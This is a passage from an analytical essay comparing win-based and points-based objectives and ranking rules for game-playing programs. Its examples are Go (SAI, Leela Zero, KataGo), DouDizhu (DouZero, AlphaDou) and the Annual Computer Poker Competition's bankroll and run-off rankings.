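This experiment is close to the test that LZS lacked, because it uses the same network with different objectives. If Black's games are included, the greediest setting in the table lowered the win rate against an equal opponent from about 50% to 40%, a loss of roughly 70 Elo, whereas LZS trailed SAI by 1,500 Elo. That suggests LZS was weaker mostly because it learned poorly, and relatively little because it played for points. The evidence isn't conclusive, since SAI still gave winning some weight and switched to points only when ahead. Without that restriction, the greedier settings lost strength quickly against equal opponents, partly because SAI, when losing, added bonus points to its own score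 and overrated its position.

#### A ranking that depends on the measure

Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with a strong 9×9 version of Leela Zero, which plays only for the win. Each program played 200 games as White against W3, with SAI set to λ = 1 and μ = 0. Two strong amateurs then scored a random sample of 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played each game.

| | Leela Zero | SAI |
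|---|---|---|
| Wins against W3 | 200 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Mean margin in sampled wins | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Sampled wins without a suboptimal move | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wins in their own match | 359 of 400 | 41 of 400 |

Leela Zero is ahead on wins against W3 and far ahead in the direct match. SAI has the larger mean margin against W3, and its few defeats can't change that. They make up 3% of its games, so SAI would have to lose them by about 300 points on average to bring its mean margin down to Leela Zero's, but White can't lose by more than 88.5 points on this board, even with the komi against it. An organiser who ranked the two programs by margin against W3 would have put SAI first, although it loses nine games in ten to Leela Zero.

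The comparison shows that, of two programs, the one that beats a weak opponent by a larger margin can be much weaker. Playing for points may not have caused that defeat, because the two programs also used different networks.

#### Handicap games and matches with people

The strong SAI networks could also win after giving their opponent points at the start. They won 97% of even games against W3, 64% after giving it 6 points, and 16% after giving it 8. When they gave 6 points in games against themselves, they won only 6%.

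When SAI is losing, the same settings give it imaginary bonus points, as dynamic komi did for Pachi. In one severe handicap, with two stones on the board and some komi in return, λ = 0.5 raised the win rates of two of the three networks from under 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third. In milder handicaps the effect was inconsistent, and λ = 1 never did better than 0.5.

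In May 2019 SAI beat the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo 3–0 in even games. It then beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of near-professional strength, 4–1 in a match with varying komi, winning one game and losing one when it gave up 6 points relative to normal komi. These matches are good evidence of strength on a 9×9 board, but they don't test whether SAI can play for a larger margin, because its developers wanted to win and so set λ and μ to 0 for every game. They noticed that SAI played some suboptimal moves, as expected with that setting.

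### Rewarding an outcome by its rank

KataGo's *c* and SAI's λ both require someone to decide how much the margin should matter. Dan Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid that decision in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*. Their program's reward for a game is the share of recent self-play games in which the player on the same side did worse.

As the program improves, a win that would have ranked above most early games may fall below average, so the reward continues to favour play that improves on the program's recent results.

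The method doesn't really do without an exchange rate, because the recent games supply one. Suppose a player's side lost 40 of the last 100 games and won 60, all by different margins. The narrowest win beats 40 games and earns 0.40. The narrowest loss earns 0.39 and the largest win 0.99. A player with the narrowest win in hand who can gamble on the largest, at the risk of the narrowest loss, should accept any risk up to

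$$\frac{0.99 - 0.40}{0.99 - 0.39} \approx 98\%$$

That is even bolder than the margin-only agent in the earlier example. In a ranking, the step from losing to winning counts the same as any other step between neighbouring outcomes.

Schmidt and colleagues anticipated this and offer a version with a bonus for winning. It compares games in pairs, and the better game earns less credit if it is only a bigger win or a smaller loss than the other. The size of that credit is another number someone has to choose. If it is half the full amount, the acceptable risk in the example falls to about 54%.

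They tested the method on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. Each player has a chess king and wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. The secondary aim was to win in fewer moves, so the experiment didn't directly test a margin measured in points. After every 25 training games, they had each agent play 18 games against a perfect player and gave it penalty points for falling short.

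An agent with a hand-tuned reward for speed learned perfect play quickly. The rank-based agent started more slowly because its first games were random and offered no useful comparisons, but it then caught up. Adding the bonus for winning helped at first, but that agent then stopped improving for a while before making progress again.

Agents rewarded only for the result had the most trouble. They learned slack moves that kept a theoretical win but delayed it, and against a perfect opponent they sometimes delayed until the game timed out as a draw. The penalty points came from the hand-tuned reward, so they favour the agent trained on it, but letting a won game time out is a failure by any measure. The paper leaves to future research whether ranks would work as well for points in Go.

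### KataGo against exact endgame solutions

All of these methods make a program favour a safer or larger lead. How much that matters depends on how often a strong program loses a small lead. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) measured this with endgames that another program can solve exactly.

Most of the board in these endgames already belongs to one side or the other, and the remaining fights are independent. The solver analyses each fight separately and combines the answers. Husna and Müller started with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions with clearer boundaries, and generated several hundred easier positions from them.

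With a strong network and 100 simulations per move, KataGo found a correct first move in 73.6% of the original problems and 98.3% of the 126 positions taken from perfectly played games. As the limit increased towards 102,400 simulations, its success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one problem, even after more than 200,000 simulations, KataGo still ranked a losing move above the only winning move, which it gave less than a 40% chance.

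KataGo then played the positions out against the solver. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, reports that KataGo kept the win in 109 of 120 games (90.8%) from the perfect-play positions and in all 333 games from a simpler set. The thesis gives 100 simulations per move for these matches, while the paper gives 500. The 120 positions come from only nine problems, and many are successive moves of the same game, so one weakness could account for several of the 11 losses.

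Even so, a program far stronger than any human lost about one in eleven of these theoretically won games. A half-point lead that KataGo evaluates as safe may therefore still be lost. This result supports keeping a few spare points, although it doesn't show that 0.4 is the right weight for them.

The Alberta tests also show that when several moves win, KataGo doesn't always choose the best one. The solver gives each move an *incentive*, a measure of how much it improves the position, and in most positions one incentive is better than all the others. In the simpler set, KataGo always chose a winning or otherwise optimal move, but it chose one with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that it concentrates on finding any win and hasn't learned the small differences between moves.

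A move with a lower incentive can still lead to the best possible result, so the other 26.2% did not necessarily lose points. In one clear example of a lost point, KataGo was playing Black in a position already lost by half a point and chose a move that let the solver win by 1.5.

Husna left most of KataGo's settings at their defaults and didn't vary the weight on points. The problems would be a poor test of that weight anyway, since with a half-point lead almost any lost point also loses the game. Lowering Black's score by, say, 5 points in the same endgames would leave White room for slack moves. KataGo could then play each position with and without its reward for points, and the solver could count the points KataGo gave away and the games it lost.

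## DouDizhu: the same program trained once for wins and once for points

Leela Zero Score and SAI differed in more than their training targets, so we can't tell from them how much the target alone mattered. Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *DouZero* by training the same program to play the card game DouDizhu twice, once for wins and once for points. When the two versions played each other, the points-trained one lost most of the games but finished ahead on points.

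### How a bomb changes the stake

DouDizhu, or "Fighting the Landlord", is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against a team of two peasants. Each player gets 17 cards from a pack of 54, and the landlord takes the three that are left. A player leads with a single card or a combination, such as a pair or a run of five, and the others must pass or beat it with a higher one of the same kind. If both pass, the same player leads again. The landlord wins by running out of cards first, and the peasants both win if either of them runs out first.

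Four cards of the same rank make a *bomb*, which beats every ordinary combination. Only a higher bomb or the *rocket*, the two jokers together, can beat it. Each bomb or rocket doubles the stake, so after two bombs, a game that started at 1 point per peasant is worth 4 points to each peasant. The landlord wins or loses twice as much as each peasant, which is 8 points in this case.

Playing a bomb doubles the stake, so an agent trained for points loses twice as many points if it plays one and still loses the game. An agent trained only for wins can ignore the stake because all losses count the same, and the only drawback of playing a bomb is that it uses up those cards.

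Suppose a player wins with probability *p* without playing a bomb and with probability *q* after playing it. At a stake of *s*, the expected points are *s*(2*p* − 1) without the bomb and 2*s*(2*q* − 1) with it. The bomb is therefore better for points when

$$q > \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

while a player who wants only to win needs *q* > *p*.

| Chance of winning without the bomb | Chance needed with it, for wins | Chance needed with it, for points |
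|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 20% | over 35% |
| 50% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 80% | over 80% | over 65% |

When losing, the points player should hold back a bomb that helps only a little. When winning, the same player should accept a lower chance of winning to double the stake. A bomb that lowers the chance from 80% to 70% still raises the expected points from 0.6 to 0.8 times the original stake. (The formula ignores any bombs that the players might use later.)

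### One program, two objectives

Like AlphaZero, DouZero trains a neural network on self-play games labelled with their outcomes. The network predicts a value for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest value, without search. The label is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss in the win-trained version, and the number of points won or lost in the points-trained version.

Two settings that may have handicapped Leela Zero Score matter less in DouZero. DouZero explores by playing a random move 1% of the time, however large the values are. Its network predicts only values, so no second task competes with value prediction.

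The two versions played each deal twice, swapping sides, so each played both roles equally often. The points-trained version won 36.2% of its games as landlord and 51.5% as the peasants, for an overall win rate of (36.2 + 51.5)/2 ≈ 43.8%. It averaged −0.310 points a game as landlord and +0.448 as the peasants, for an overall average of (−0.310 + 0.448)/2 ≈ +0.07.

The win-trained version won 56.2% of games against the points-trained version, which makes it about 43 Elo stronger by win rate. The points-trained version is still stronger when measured by points, gaining about 7 every hundred games. Because it won only 43.8% of games, its average win must have been at least 28% larger than its average loss.

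The lead in points is small but probably real. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016 points for DouDizhu matches of 10,000 deals. If the two versions of DouZero played that many deals, as the programs did in Zha and colleagues' main tournament, the lead is more than four standard errors above zero.

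Each version also played against itself, which completes the set of pairings.

| Landlord | Peasants | Landlord's win rate | Landlord's points a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-trained | Win-trained | 41.6% | −0.411 |
| Points-trained | Win-trained | 36.2% | −0.310 |
| Win-trained | Points-trained | 48.5% | −0.448 |
| Points-trained | Points-trained | 42.8% | −0.435 |

A landlord trained for points has a win rate 5 or 6 percentage points lower than one trained for wins, but it loses fewer points, whether the peasants it faces were trained for points or for wins. Peasants trained for points have a win rate about 7 percentage points lower than peasants trained for wins, but they make more points. The smallest differences in points could be due to chance, but all four differences favour the agents trained for points.

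### How each version did against DeltaDou

DeltaDou, an earlier program that played about as well as top human players, had trained for points. Both versions of DouZero beat it on both measures.

| Version of DouZero | Win rate against DeltaDou | Points a game |
|---|---|---|
| Win-trained | 58.6% | +0.152 |
| Points-trained | 52.5% | +0.258 |

Zha and colleagues report that DouZero wins 58.6% of games against DeltaDou and gains 0.258 points a game, but the first figure comes from a version trained for wins and the second from a version trained for points. They describe each version as only slightly worse on the measure it wasn't trained for. The difference looks larger when compared with DouZero's lead over DeltaDou. By win rate, the win-trained version leads by 60 Elo and the points-trained version by about 17. By points, the win-trained version's lead is about three-fifths of the points-trained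 version's.

The scoring advantage of training for points almost disappeared when the players bid to become landlord, as they do in real games. Each version of DouZero played 100,000 deals at a table with DeltaDou and a program trained on human games. The win-trained version won 58.0% of its games and averaged 0.315 points a game, while the points-trained version won 53.5% and averaged 0.323. Neither version had trained with bidding, however, and training for points might help more if it included bidding.

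Zha and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings from points. They treated the program with more points over a deal's two games as the winner of that deal, so a 1-point lead counted the same as a 16-point lead.

### The same hand played two ways

Zha and colleagues observed that the win-trained version used bombs aggressively, even in games it went on to lose. The points-trained version was cautious with bombs when it might lose but tried to play every bomb it had when it expected to win.

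In one logged deal, the landlord had a strong hand that included four 5s. The win-trained landlord played them together with a pair of 7s and a pair of jacks, a legal eight-card combination that doesn't count as a bomb. Both peasants passed, although one still held a bomb of four 4s. The landlord won on the next move with three 8s and a 9, and the stake never doubled.

The points-trained landlord kept the 5s and played other cards until it had only a 6, the four 5s and two jacks. It then led the 6, which the peasants beat with a 7 and then a 2. The landlord played the 5s as a bomb, which doubled the stake, and won with the jacks. This approach took more turns and gave the peasants more chances to take control, but it won twice as many points.

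In another deal, both landlords won and the stake doubled twice in each game. The points-trained landlord played two bombs. The win-trained landlord played only one, but a peasant then played the rocket against it. The two versions can therefore play differently in a single game and still finish with the same score. Zha and colleagues chose these deals as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the two versions play differently.

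### Botzone's points for combinations

Botzone, a Peking University platform where programs compete, uses a third measure. Two programs play a match of two games, swapping roles after the first. The winner of each game gets 2 points. Both sides also earn credits, each worth a hundredth of a point, for the combinations they play: 1 for a single card, 2 for a pair, 6 for a run of five or more cards, 10 for a bomb and 16 for the rocket. The program with more points wins the match, and the Elo ratings depend on who wins each match.

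A bomb adds only 0.1 points, so credits can't make up for losing both games, but they decide the match when each program wins once. If two equal programs play separate deals and the landlord wins 41.6% of the time, as when the win-trained DouZero plays itself, one program wins both games in 2 × 0.416 × 0.584 ≈ 49% of matches, and credits decide the other 51%.

Those matches may reward odd play. A bomb earns credits even in a lost game and never doubles the loss, so a losing program should play every bomb it can before the game ends. Splitting a run of eight cards into a run of five and three single cards is usually a slower way to empty a hand, but it earns 9 credits instead of 6.

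Zha and colleagues entered the win-trained version of DouZero on Botzone, where it ranked first among 344 programs in October 2020. They thought a version trained on Botzone's own scoring would probably do better. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported in *DouZero+* that DouZero had fallen to about 20th, while their own points-trained program stayed in the top five. Their program also predicted an opponent's cards and trained on more evenly matched deals, so the leaderboard doesn't show which objective works better on Botzone.

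### Later programs mostly chose points

Zhao and colleagues trained and tested only for points, which they say they did for simplicity. Most of the later programs described here also use points, but one combines them with the chance of winning.

That program is AlphaDou, which Lei and Lei (2024), in *ALPHADOU*, trained to bid as well as play. For each move, its network estimates the chance of winning *p*, the average score in a win *Q*<sub>w</sub> and the average score in a loss *Q*<sub>l</sub>. The expected score is

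$$Q = p\,Q_w + (1-p)\,Q_l$$

AlphaDou keeps the moves whose expected score is within 5% of the best, then plays the one most likely to win. Points therefore come first and win probability decides between near-ties, the reverse of match play in Scrabble. Because the 5% is relative to the best score, the margin shrinks in close games. If the best move is worth 2 points, the others must be worth more than 1.9 to be considered, but if it is worth 0.1, they must be worth more than 0.095.

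Once nobody can play another bomb or earn the bonus for shutting out the other side, AlphaDou chooses moves only by their chance of winning, *p*. The stake is then fixed and the expected score is the stake times 2*p* − 1, so the move most likely to win also has the highest expected score.

Lei and Lei tested the idea on DouZero's two networks, using the points network to narrow down the moves and the win network to choose among them. Over 4,000 deals against the points network alone, the combination won 51.9% of its games and gained 0.088 points a game, so taking winning into account also improved the score. One likely reason is that scores vary much more than wins and losses, which makes the points estimates noisier. When two moves have nearly the same estimated score, the chance of winning may be a better guide to which is worth more points.

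A program's lead in points depends on the scoring rules. In 4,000 matches with bidding, AlphaDou beat DouZero by 0.576 points a game if only bombs changed the stake. When Lei and Lei also counted the bids and the shut-out bonus, its lead was 1.585 points a game.

Sokota and colleagues evaluated the Stratego version of their 2025 program, Ataraxos, by win rate but the DouDizhu version by points. The DouDizhu version beat DouZero by 0.350 points a game and PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.199. A lead of 0.199 is nearly three times what the points-trained DouZero had when it won only 43.8% of its games. Ataraxos may well win more games than PerfectDou, but its lead in points doesn't guarantee that.

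Fan and Farina also chose points in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their landlord wins or loses 2 × 2<sup>*B*</sup> points, where *B* is the number of bombs. Their program beat PerfectDou after the same amount of training. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) instead uses a DouDizhu prompt in which the objective is to get rid of all one's cards first, which means winning.

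### Points as a training signal in Wizard and Carcassonne

Programs in two other games did well by maximising points, but neither study compared them with a version that maximised wins.

In the card game Wizard, four players predict in each of 15 rounds how many tricks they will take. A correct bid of *x* earns 20 + 10*x* points, and a wrong one loses 10 points for every trick it is off. The highest total wins. *Improving Bidding and Playing Strategies in the Trick-Taking game Wizard* (Schumacher and Pleines, 2022) trained an agent to maximise its own score in each round. After further training against rule-based players, it won 80% of 10,000 full games against three of them, compared with the 25% expected of an equally strong player.

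Schumacher and Pleines conclude that points are a good objective for winning the whole game. Their result supports this for play against weak opponents, but an agent trained on wins might have done even better. Their agent's inputs don't include the players' totals, so it can't bid higher when it is far behind going into the last round. A correct bid of 6 earns 80 points and a correct bid of 2 earns only 40, so the larger bid may be the only way to catch the leader, even if it usually fails.

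The agent also has no reason to spoil a rival's bid unless doing so helps its own. The rule-based players bid more accurately when they faced trained agents than when they faced one another. As in high score Scrabble, maximising one's own score can leave opponents better off.

In *Playing Carcassonne with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Valdez Ameneyro, Galván and Kuri Morales (2020) tested search programs on the tile-laying game Carcassonne. They rewarded every program with the difference between the two players' scores instead of its own score. They argue that a program rewarded only for the result would miss chances to extend a lead or reduce a deficit.

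That claim is too strong. As in Go, a program that averages results stops distinguishing between margins only when it wins or loses nearly all its simulations. A version rewarded for wins would have tested the argument, but all the programs were rewarded for the margin.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search won 88.6% of games when it went first and 77.1% when it went second against Star2.5, a search based on minimax. Its mean margins were about 20 and 17 points, so both measures favour the same program. Results against a random player were a less reliable guide to which program was stronger. The ordinary version and a variant that shares information between similar moves both beat the random player in every game, and the variant had the larger average margin, 95.7 points to 93.5. In 200 games against each other, however, the ordinary version won 56.5% and finished 1.3 points ahead on average.

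## The Annual Computer Poker Competition: one field of programs, two winners

Poker players play for chips, so the margin is itself the goal. The organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017, still had to choose how to combine the chips from many matches. In most years they ranked similar fields of programs under two rules, which often produced different winners.

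### Why poker players count chips per hand

Most of the events were *heads-up* (two-player) Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can match the opponent's bet, raise it, or fold, which gives up the hand and any chips already bet. Bet sizes are fixed in *limit* games, while players in *no-limit* games can bet any number of their remaining chips.

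The share of hands won is a poor measure of how well someone plays, because good players fold weak hands early and lose only a little on them. A player who wins 30% of hands by 10 chips and loses the other 70% by 2 chips gains an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 chips a hand. AAAI (2010), the AI research association that hosted the competition, listed "the desire to maximize utility instead of simply winning" among the features that set poker apart from other games.

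Researchers therefore report the mean margin per hand, which poker players confusingly call a win rate. The early competitions measured it in small bets, the lower of the two fixed bet sizes in limit games. *Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) gives the example of a game with $10 and $20 bets, where winning 0.1 small bets a hand means a profit of $1 a hand. Later results use thousandths of a big blind. In limit hold'em the small bet and the big blind are the same size, so 0.1 small bets is 100 thousandths of a big blind.

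A program that folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because it loses a whole big blind half the time and half of one otherwise. Professionals aim to win at least 50 thousandths per hand, according to *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011).

#### Playing the same cards from both seats

Luck can easily hide differences this small, so the competition used *duplicate matches*. Two programs play a series of hands, then the organisers wipe the programs' memories and have them play the same cards with the seats swapped. Suppose one program wins 8 small bets with a pair of aces, and its opponent wins only 6 when it gets the aces. The first program is 2 small bets ahead over the two hands. That lead is a better measure of its play than the 8-bet win, which mostly reflects the strength of the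 aces.

The organisers also gave both players a full stack of chips at the start of every hand, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). A program therefore could not go broke and had no reason to protect a lead by playing safe, as it might in a tournament where the last player with chips wins.

Swapping seats removes only part of the luck, because the two programs may bet differently and end the hand at different points. In later tests with no-limit programs, Lisý and Bowling combined duplicate matches with another technique for reducing luck (*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, 2016). This reduced the uncertainty by about 20%, roughly as much as playing 50% more hands would have.

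### Total bankroll and matches won in 2006

The simplest ranking rule is *total bankroll*, which ranks programs by average winnings against all the others. The organisers used it for the main tournament in 2006, when each pair of programs played 40,000 hands of limit hold'em. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) gives the result of every match in small bets per hand.

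| Program | Against Hyperborean | Against BluffBot | Against Monash-BPP | Against Teddy | Average | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | – | +0.051 | +0.723 | +0.407 | +0.394 | 3 |
| BluffBot | −0.051 | – | +0.527 | −0.190 | +0.095 | 1 |
| Monash-BPP | −0.723 | −0.527 | – | +1.168 | −0.027 | 1 |
| Teddy | −0.407 | +0.190 | −1.168 | – | −0.462 | 1 |

Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, won every match. The three programs below it formed a cycle: BluffBot beat Monash-BPP, Monash-BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot. These three tied on matches won, but on total bankroll the highest finished more than half a small bet ahead of the lowest.

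Luck doesn't explain the cycle, because even its closest match, Teddy's win over BluffBot, had a margin more than six times its standard deviation of 0.029. Giving each program a single rating can't reproduce such a cycle, because each of the three programs would need a higher rating than the one it beat.

Total bankroll ranks programs by how much they win, so the ranking depends on who else entered. BluffBot finished clearly ahead of Teddy because of their results against Monash-BPP. Without that program, BluffBot would have averaged −0.120 and Teddy −0.109, which is too close to separate them.

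The organisers ranked a second tournament that year by matches won. According to the University of Alberta's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006), they created it to accommodate GS2, a Carnegie Mellon University program that needed up to a minute per hand. GS2 took Teddy's place in the field. Hyperborean won three matches, BluffBot two, GS2 one and Monash-BPP none. Ranking them by average winnings would have given the same order, because the results contained no cycle and no weaker program had unusually large wins.

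Counting matches has its own weakness because a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* lists three limit programs with six wins and two losses each, and they too form a cycle. But their margins over each other are only 0.007, 0.004 and 0.003 small bets a hand, all smaller than their uncertainties, so this cycle could easily be due to chance.

### Instant run-off

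The third rule, *instant run-off*, removes the program with the lowest average winnings, recalculates the averages among the rest, and repeats this until one program is left. It requires no further hands of poker, because the organisers already have the result of every match.

The no-limit event of 2008 shows how much this can change. The figures are again small bets a hand.

| Program | Average with four programs | With three | With two |
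|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2-Beta | +1.378 | −0.618 | removed |
| BluffBot 3.0 | +1.023 | +0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean08 | +0.954 | +0.367 | +0.109 |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | removed | |

Tartanian2-Beta had the largest bankroll because it won 5.37 small bets a hand from Ballarat, more than twice what either of the other top-three programs won from Ballarat. It lost to both of those programs, so once Ballarat was eliminated and those winnings no longer counted, Tartanian2-Beta was eliminated next. The run-off ranked the top three in the reverse of their bankroll order.

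Heavy wins over weak opponents had a similar effect in that year's limit event. GS4-Beta came first of nine on total bankroll but won only four of its eight matches. It lost to each of the next four programs on the bankroll list, by at most 0.036 small bets a hand, and made up for it by winning about 0.7 a hand from each of the two weakest programs. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won all eight of its matches but finished third on bankroll, because it won only 0.48 and 0.57 a hand from those two.

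### Different winners in 2010 and 2017

In 2010 the organisers held a bankroll event and a run-off event for each type of poker. The University of Alberta (2010) lists Marv Andersen's PULPO as the winner of the heads-up limit event on total bankroll and David Lin's Rockhopper as the winner of the run-off. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by about 9 thousandths of a big blind a hand, but Johanson and colleagues explain that its style did better against weak opponents. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, Little.Rock won the 2012 no-limit bankroll event by taking many chips from weak programs, while Hyperborean never lost a match and won the run-off.

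The organiser Kevin Waugh posted the results of the last competition in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (2017). They are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Program | Total bankroll | Place | Run-off score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 329.7 ± 10.8 | 1 | – | 1 |
| PokerBot5 | 327.1 ± 10.7 | 2 | −209.5 ± 10.8 | 5 |
| Feste | 305.3 ± 11.2 | 3 | −35.5 ± 8.5 | 2 |
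| HITCZ | 246.1 ± 13.0 | 4 | −67.5 ± 8.8 | 3 |
| Slumbot | 34.1 ± 13.2 | 7 | −107.1 ± 12.8 | 6 |

PokerBot5 was so close to Intermission on bankroll that Waugh put the confidence in their order at just over 65%. Its fall to fifth in the run-off is far too large to be due to chance. A program's run-off score is its average against only the programs that finished above it, so PokerBot5 lost about 209 thousandths a hand to the top four. To average +327 against all twelve opponents, it must have won nearly 600 a hand from the other eight. (This is approximate, because two teams entered different versions in the two events.)

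Slumbot finished one place below PokerBot5, although its run-off score looks better. When six programs were left, Slumbot had the lowest average, −107, so PokerBot5's average at that point must have been higher. PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 a hand to the top four, so it must have beaten Slumbot by more than 300 a hand. Slumbot therefore lost no more than about 58 a hand on average to the top four, a much better record than PokerBot5's, and was eliminated first because of its heavy loss to PokerBot5.

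So the run-off also rewards heavy wins. It only stops counting those against programs that it has already removed.

### Playing to be unbeatable and playing to exploit

The two rules favour different kinds of strategy. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. An *exploitative* strategy deviates from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes.

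Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. But it loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

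Poker suits equilibrium players better, because many mistakes lose chips even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016) gives examples from 2013. Zbot, a near-equilibrium program, won 187 thousandths a hand from the University of Namur's entry, and no program won more than 213 from it. But against Slugathorus, Zbot won 449 while another program won 1,564. A near-equilibrium program can therefore do well on total bankroll, but it may win far fewer chips than it could when the field includes a very weak player.

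Computing an exact equilibrium for hold'em was impractical in these competitions because the game is too large, so the programs solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as the same. The remaining errors in their strategies left them exploitable, at least in theory.

#### Two versions of one program

Teams had good reason to enter a separate program for each scoring rule. In 2007 the limit events were called "Limit Equilibrium" and "Limit Bankroll", and the University of Alberta won them with different programs. By 2010 the Alberta team was labelling its entries TBR for total bankroll and IRO for instant run-off.

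Bard compares how the two versions of Hyperborean from the 2013 limit competition performed against the same eight opponents. The run-off version was a near-equilibrium strategy. The bankroll version switched between four strategies built to exploit earlier competitors. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Opponent | Bankroll version | Run-off version |
|---|---|---|
| Marv | −37 | +15 |
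| Zbot | −26 | +10 |
| Neo Poker Lab | −32 | −11 |
| Little Rock | −11 | +22 |
| ProPokerTools | −8 | +27 |
| HITSZ | +159 | +157 |
| LIACC | +527 | +390 |
| Slugathorus | +617 | +441 |
| **Average** | **+149** | **+131** |

The bankroll version wins more chips overall but only three of the eight matches, while the run-off version wins seven. Against the first five opponents, the ones a run-off would keep longest, the bankroll version averages −23 and the run-off version +13. Each version does better under the rule it was built for. As with the two versions of DouZero, which one looks stronger depends on the measure, although this comparison is less controlled because the run-off version also used a more detailed model of the game.

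A program can gain by exploiting opponents only if they have weaknesses it can find. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013), Bard, Johanson and colleagues built a program from four strategies designed to counter competitors from 2010. During a match, it estimated how much each strategy would have earned and relied more on the best ones. When they tested it against the 2011 field, it won 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand and would have beaten that year's bankroll winner, Calamari, which won 277. In 2012 Alberta entered a similar program, which came fourth, averaging 7 to the winner's 29. Most of that field probably played close to equilibrium, so there was little to exploit.

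A program can win on bankroll without adapting during a match. Calamari and several later bankroll winners, all by Andersen, played fixed strategies that a neural network had learned by imitating past winners. Bard says it is unclear why they won so much from weak opponents.

### Kingmakers and the cap on winnings

A very weak program can act as a *kingmaker*, deciding a bankroll event by losing more to one contender than to another. Faulty programs had done this in several competitions. From 2013 the organisers capped the winnings that counted from any one opponent at 750 thousandths a hand, the amount a program loses by always folding. Although this cap limited the reward for exploiting weak opponents, the organisers also added deliberately weak programs to the limit event to give exploitative play a target.

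Marv won the 2013 limit event with 200 and Feste came second with 179, but Feste would have won with 210 without the cap. In 2014 Slugathorus finished eighth with the cap and would have finished third without it, partly because it won 984 a hand from one of the planted programs, compared with Hyperborean's 272 from the same program.

A cap makes sense if a huge win over a broken program is weak evidence of skill. The 2013 results offer some support, since the program that took 1,564 a hand from Slugathorus was apparently LIACC, which finished eleventh of thirteen. But the cap also removes some of the reward for finding and fully exploiting a weakness, which the bankroll event was meant to encourage.

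### The wrong cards in 2016

In February 2016 the organisers announced that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 had won the no-limit bankroll event but come third in the run-off (Spice, 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*). It looked like another program that was better at beating weak opponents than strong ones.

The organisers had run extra matches to separate the top four programs, and a member of the competition's online community noticed that all these matches used the same sequence of cards. In *ACPC 2016* (2016), Waugh explained that he had generated 64-bit *seeds*, the numbers that determine the shuffle, for a dealing program that was written for 32-bit ones. Replaying the same cards with the seats swapped reduces luck, but repeating those cards in every match adds almost no new evidence. Waugh wrote that the effective sample size between the top programs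 was, in a sense, two.

After new matches with different cards, Baby Tartanian8 moved from third to first, ahead of Slumbot and Act1. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016) reported the correction in August. Baby Tartanian8 had therefore won under both scoring rules, and a software error had caused the apparent disagreement between them.

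The corrected result was only just statistically significant. Lisý and Bowling report that Slumbot lost to the winner by an average of 11.9 ± 10.3 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Run-offs between the top programs often depend on differences of this size, so they need far more hands than a comparison between a strong program and a weak one. The University of Alberta notes that three of the leading programs in the 2014 no-limit run-off were too close to separate.

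### Does one rule measure real strength?

Supporters of the run-off can argue that it tests programs against the best opposition, and that winning chips from a broken program proves little. Supporters of total bankroll can reply that poker players make money from other people's mistakes, so a player who can't do this lacks an important skill. Under both rules, a program's score depends on which other programs enter.

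*Exploitability* avoids that problem. It is the average amount a program would lose to an opponent that knows its whole strategy and plays the best response to it. Johanson and colleagues calculated it for some of the 2010 limit programs. PULPO could lose 399 thousandths a hand and Rockhopper 300, but Alberta's run-off entry, which had come third, could lose only 135, so each of the three measures has a different leader. Johanson and colleagues point out that an opponent that didn't already know the strategy would be unlikely to win that much, so a program with low exploitability may be protected against an opponent it will never meet.

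The no-limit programs give a stronger reason not to treat exploitability as a measure of strength. Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested, including Slumbot and Act1 from 2016, could lose more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Act1 did better than Slumbot in this test, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. A program that folds every hand loses at most 750, so exploitability would rank it above all of them, yet it would lose to every opponent that doesn't fold first.

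## Rating formulas that count the margin

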